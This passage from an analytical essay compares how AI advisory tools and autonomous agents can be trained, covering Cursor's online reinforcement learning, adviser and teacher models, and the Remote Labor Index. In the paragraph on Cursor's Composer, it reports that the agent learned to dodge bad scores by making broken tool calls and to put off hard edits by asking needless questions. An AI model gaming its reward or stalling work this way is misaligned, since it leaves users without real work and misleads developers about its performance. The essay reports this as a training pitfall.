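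Gwern's version leaves questions of value to the person, and the substitution argument is weakest on those questions. Agents still do most of the work, so this version doesn't seem to favor advisory tools. Gwern also wants the model to produce what the user would produce "but with higher quality", which requires some way to determine which outputs are better. Tests can help with a computer program, but a model trained on the nurse's past choices would mostly have learned from someone who stayed in nursing, and it would have no standard for judging whether leaving would be better.

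*Alignment as uploading with more steps* goes further and suggests that an AI smarter than a person and aligned with them would be very difficult to build without an emulation of that person at its core. If so, the best possible adviser would contain an emulation that might be able to replace the person it advises. This seems less of a concern for narrow tools, because a partial model like the one Shu and colleagues fitted may be enough to train them.

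### Training on real use

Companies with many users may not need simulated ones. The code editor Cursor suggests edits while a programmer works, and the programmer accepts or ignores each one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains its suggestion model on these responses. It releases a version of the model, records which suggestions people accept, updates the model and repeats. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so 1,000 rounds would take two to three months.

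This loop avoids the main weakness of simulated uptake, because the responses come from real people reacting to the current model's suggestions. According to ZenML, it also trains the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above a target. A simple reward with this effect would be +3 for an accepted suggestion, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, which is positive only when p is above 25%.

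The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This benefits programmers, but mostly by saving them attention.

Acceptance measures whether people use advice, but not how well it turns out. A programmer can accept code that contains a bug, and a reward for acceptance counts it as a success. The reward also undervalues advice that people rarely take but that helps a great deal when they do. Suppose programmers act on a warning about a rare fault 20% of the time, and each time it saves ten hours of work. Under the 25% rule, the model would never show it, though it would show a completion that people accept 90% of the time and that saves two seconds. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes possible recommender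 systems trained on what users endorse in the long run instead of on short-term engagement. A code editor could move in that direction by checking whether accepted code was still there a month later, but the feedback would then take a month to arrive.

Cursor also uses this method to train Composer, its coding agent. A summary on daily.dev reports a new version every five hours, with 2.28% more of the agent's edits surviving and 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the agent learned to avoid bad scores by making broken tool calls, and to put off difficult edits by asking unnecessary questions. Training on feedback from real users therefore doesn't prevent a model from exploiting its reward, and it can improve agents as readily as advisers.

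An adviser on software releases could learn from real use in the same way, with incident records added to show how each decision turned out. Few other advisers would have enough users making enough similar decisions to do this. A nurse chooses a new career perhaps once or twice, so a career adviser with a few hundred such users would take years to learn much from them.

### Advice to another AI

A developer can also train an adviser by having it advise another AI on a task whose result can be checked. The reward is based on the advised model's actual result, so the developer doesn't have to predict how a person would respond. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write advice for larger models that the researchers could use but not modify. The adviser writes several pieces of advice on a task, and the advised model acts on each. GRPO then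 reinforces the advice that led to better results. For tax calculations, the advised model made a first attempt before receiving advice, much as a human expert might.

| Task | Advised model | Without the adviser | With the trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating taxes | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 76.8% |
| Calculating taxes | GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translating from Kalamang, a language with very little written material | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
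| Translating from Kalamang | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |

Asawa and colleagues had trained these advisers only with the two "mini" models, to save money, so the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 results show that the advice also helped stronger models. The tax test had only 25 cases, so the exact gains are uncertain. Training clearly mattered, because the untrained adviser's comments lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on taxes to 52.0%, well below what the model achieved alone. The translation adviser helped GPT-5 much less than GPT-4o mini, probably because GPT-5 already had most of the information in the advice.

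Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, trained a teacher. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model both a problem and its solution, and asked it to write an explanation for a student model. Its reward is

r = r_SS − λ × r_KL

where r_SS is higher when the student, having read the explanation, finds the correct solution more probable. The second term, r_KL, is larger when the explanation contains steps that the student would not have expected from the problem alone. Without it, the teacher could earn a high reward by repeating the solution, as the mathematics tutor did by giving away answers. The reward also distinguishes better explanations from worse ones when the student would fail in every case, so GRPO still has something to learn from.

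To test the teacher, Cetin and colleagues trained other models on its explanations and gave them new problems to solve alone. This is closer to a test of learning than asking a student to answer the same problem while it can still see the explanation. Averaged over three sets of hard questions, a 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 39.2 to 49.5, compared with 46.6 for a student trained on the polished reasoning of far larger models. A 32-billion-parameter student scored 73.2 with the teacher's explanations and 71.5 with the larger models' reasoning. So a small model trained to explain can teach other models better than much larger ones trained to solve problems.

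Neither result shows that such advice helps people. Asawa and colleagues found that advice transferred from one model to another, but models resemble one another more than they resemble people. In the hint-writing experiment, hints trained on a language model's answers helped people much less than hints trained on real people's answers. Unlike a model, a person may skip parts of a long explanation, or reject advice that contradicts their first answer to protect their reputation.

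The teacher's second reward term might still be useful in a tutor for people. A developer would need to model which steps real students find natural, which is a smaller job than simulating whole conversations. For now, advice from one AI to another mainly improves autonomous systems, because the two can finish a task without a person.

### The pace of autonomous agents

Agents are improving quickly while researchers work on simulated users. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects. Its 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average (The Decoder), and include architecture, video, data analysis and web applications (Import AI, 2026). An agent's score is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge its work to be at least as good as a paid professional's.

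| Date | Best agent's score |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | about 16% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July figure, 15.8%, is for the model Fable 5 and comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic reported the November figure for Claude Fable 5.2. The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

The index relies on people because no program can check whether an architectural drawing is as good as a professional's. The rise therefore complicates the claim that training favors whatever a machine can score. Either skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to less checkable ones, or developers have found usable ways to score design and video work. In either case, advice might improve in the same way without simulated users. But no comparable index measures how much AI improves people's decisions, so it is hard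 to know whether advisory tools are keeping up with autonomous agents.

The pace also affects the case for building simulators, because a developer who spends a year recording how experts respond to advice may find that an agent can by then do much of the experts' work. But clients still have to decide which building to commission and whether the drawings are good enough. If agents make drawings cheap, clients may have more of these decisions to make and may want help with them.

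### Simulated uptake on the five properties

The table compares advisory tools and autonomous agents more directly, using the five properties that make a task trainable. Its entries apply when the developer has fitted a simulator to real decisions and scores those decisions by their outcomes.

| Property | Agent that fixes the bug | Adviser trained on simulated uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Cents, or a dollar or two on long tasks | Cents, after paying for thousands of real decisions |
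| Delay before the score | Usually seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes if the outcomes are on record, otherwise weeks or months |
| Noise | Low | Low, if the simulator reports the probability of each decision |
| Resistance to gaming | Moderate | Low, because only tests with people reveal many of the simulator's errors |
| Closeness to the real aim | Fair | Fair for narrow decisions with known outcomes, poor or unknown for open-ended ones |

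With simulated users, feedback for training advisory tools costs only slightly more and is only slightly noisier than feedback for training autonomous agents. It arrives as quickly only when somebody has already recorded the outcome or a second model can forecast it reliably. For the engineer's release, years of incident records might be enough, except for the changes that engineers held back.

Simulation does much less for the last two properties, which matter more once the others improve. When scores are cheap, fast and have little noise, the developer can run many more attempts, and each attempt is another chance to find a message that works on the simulator but not on people.
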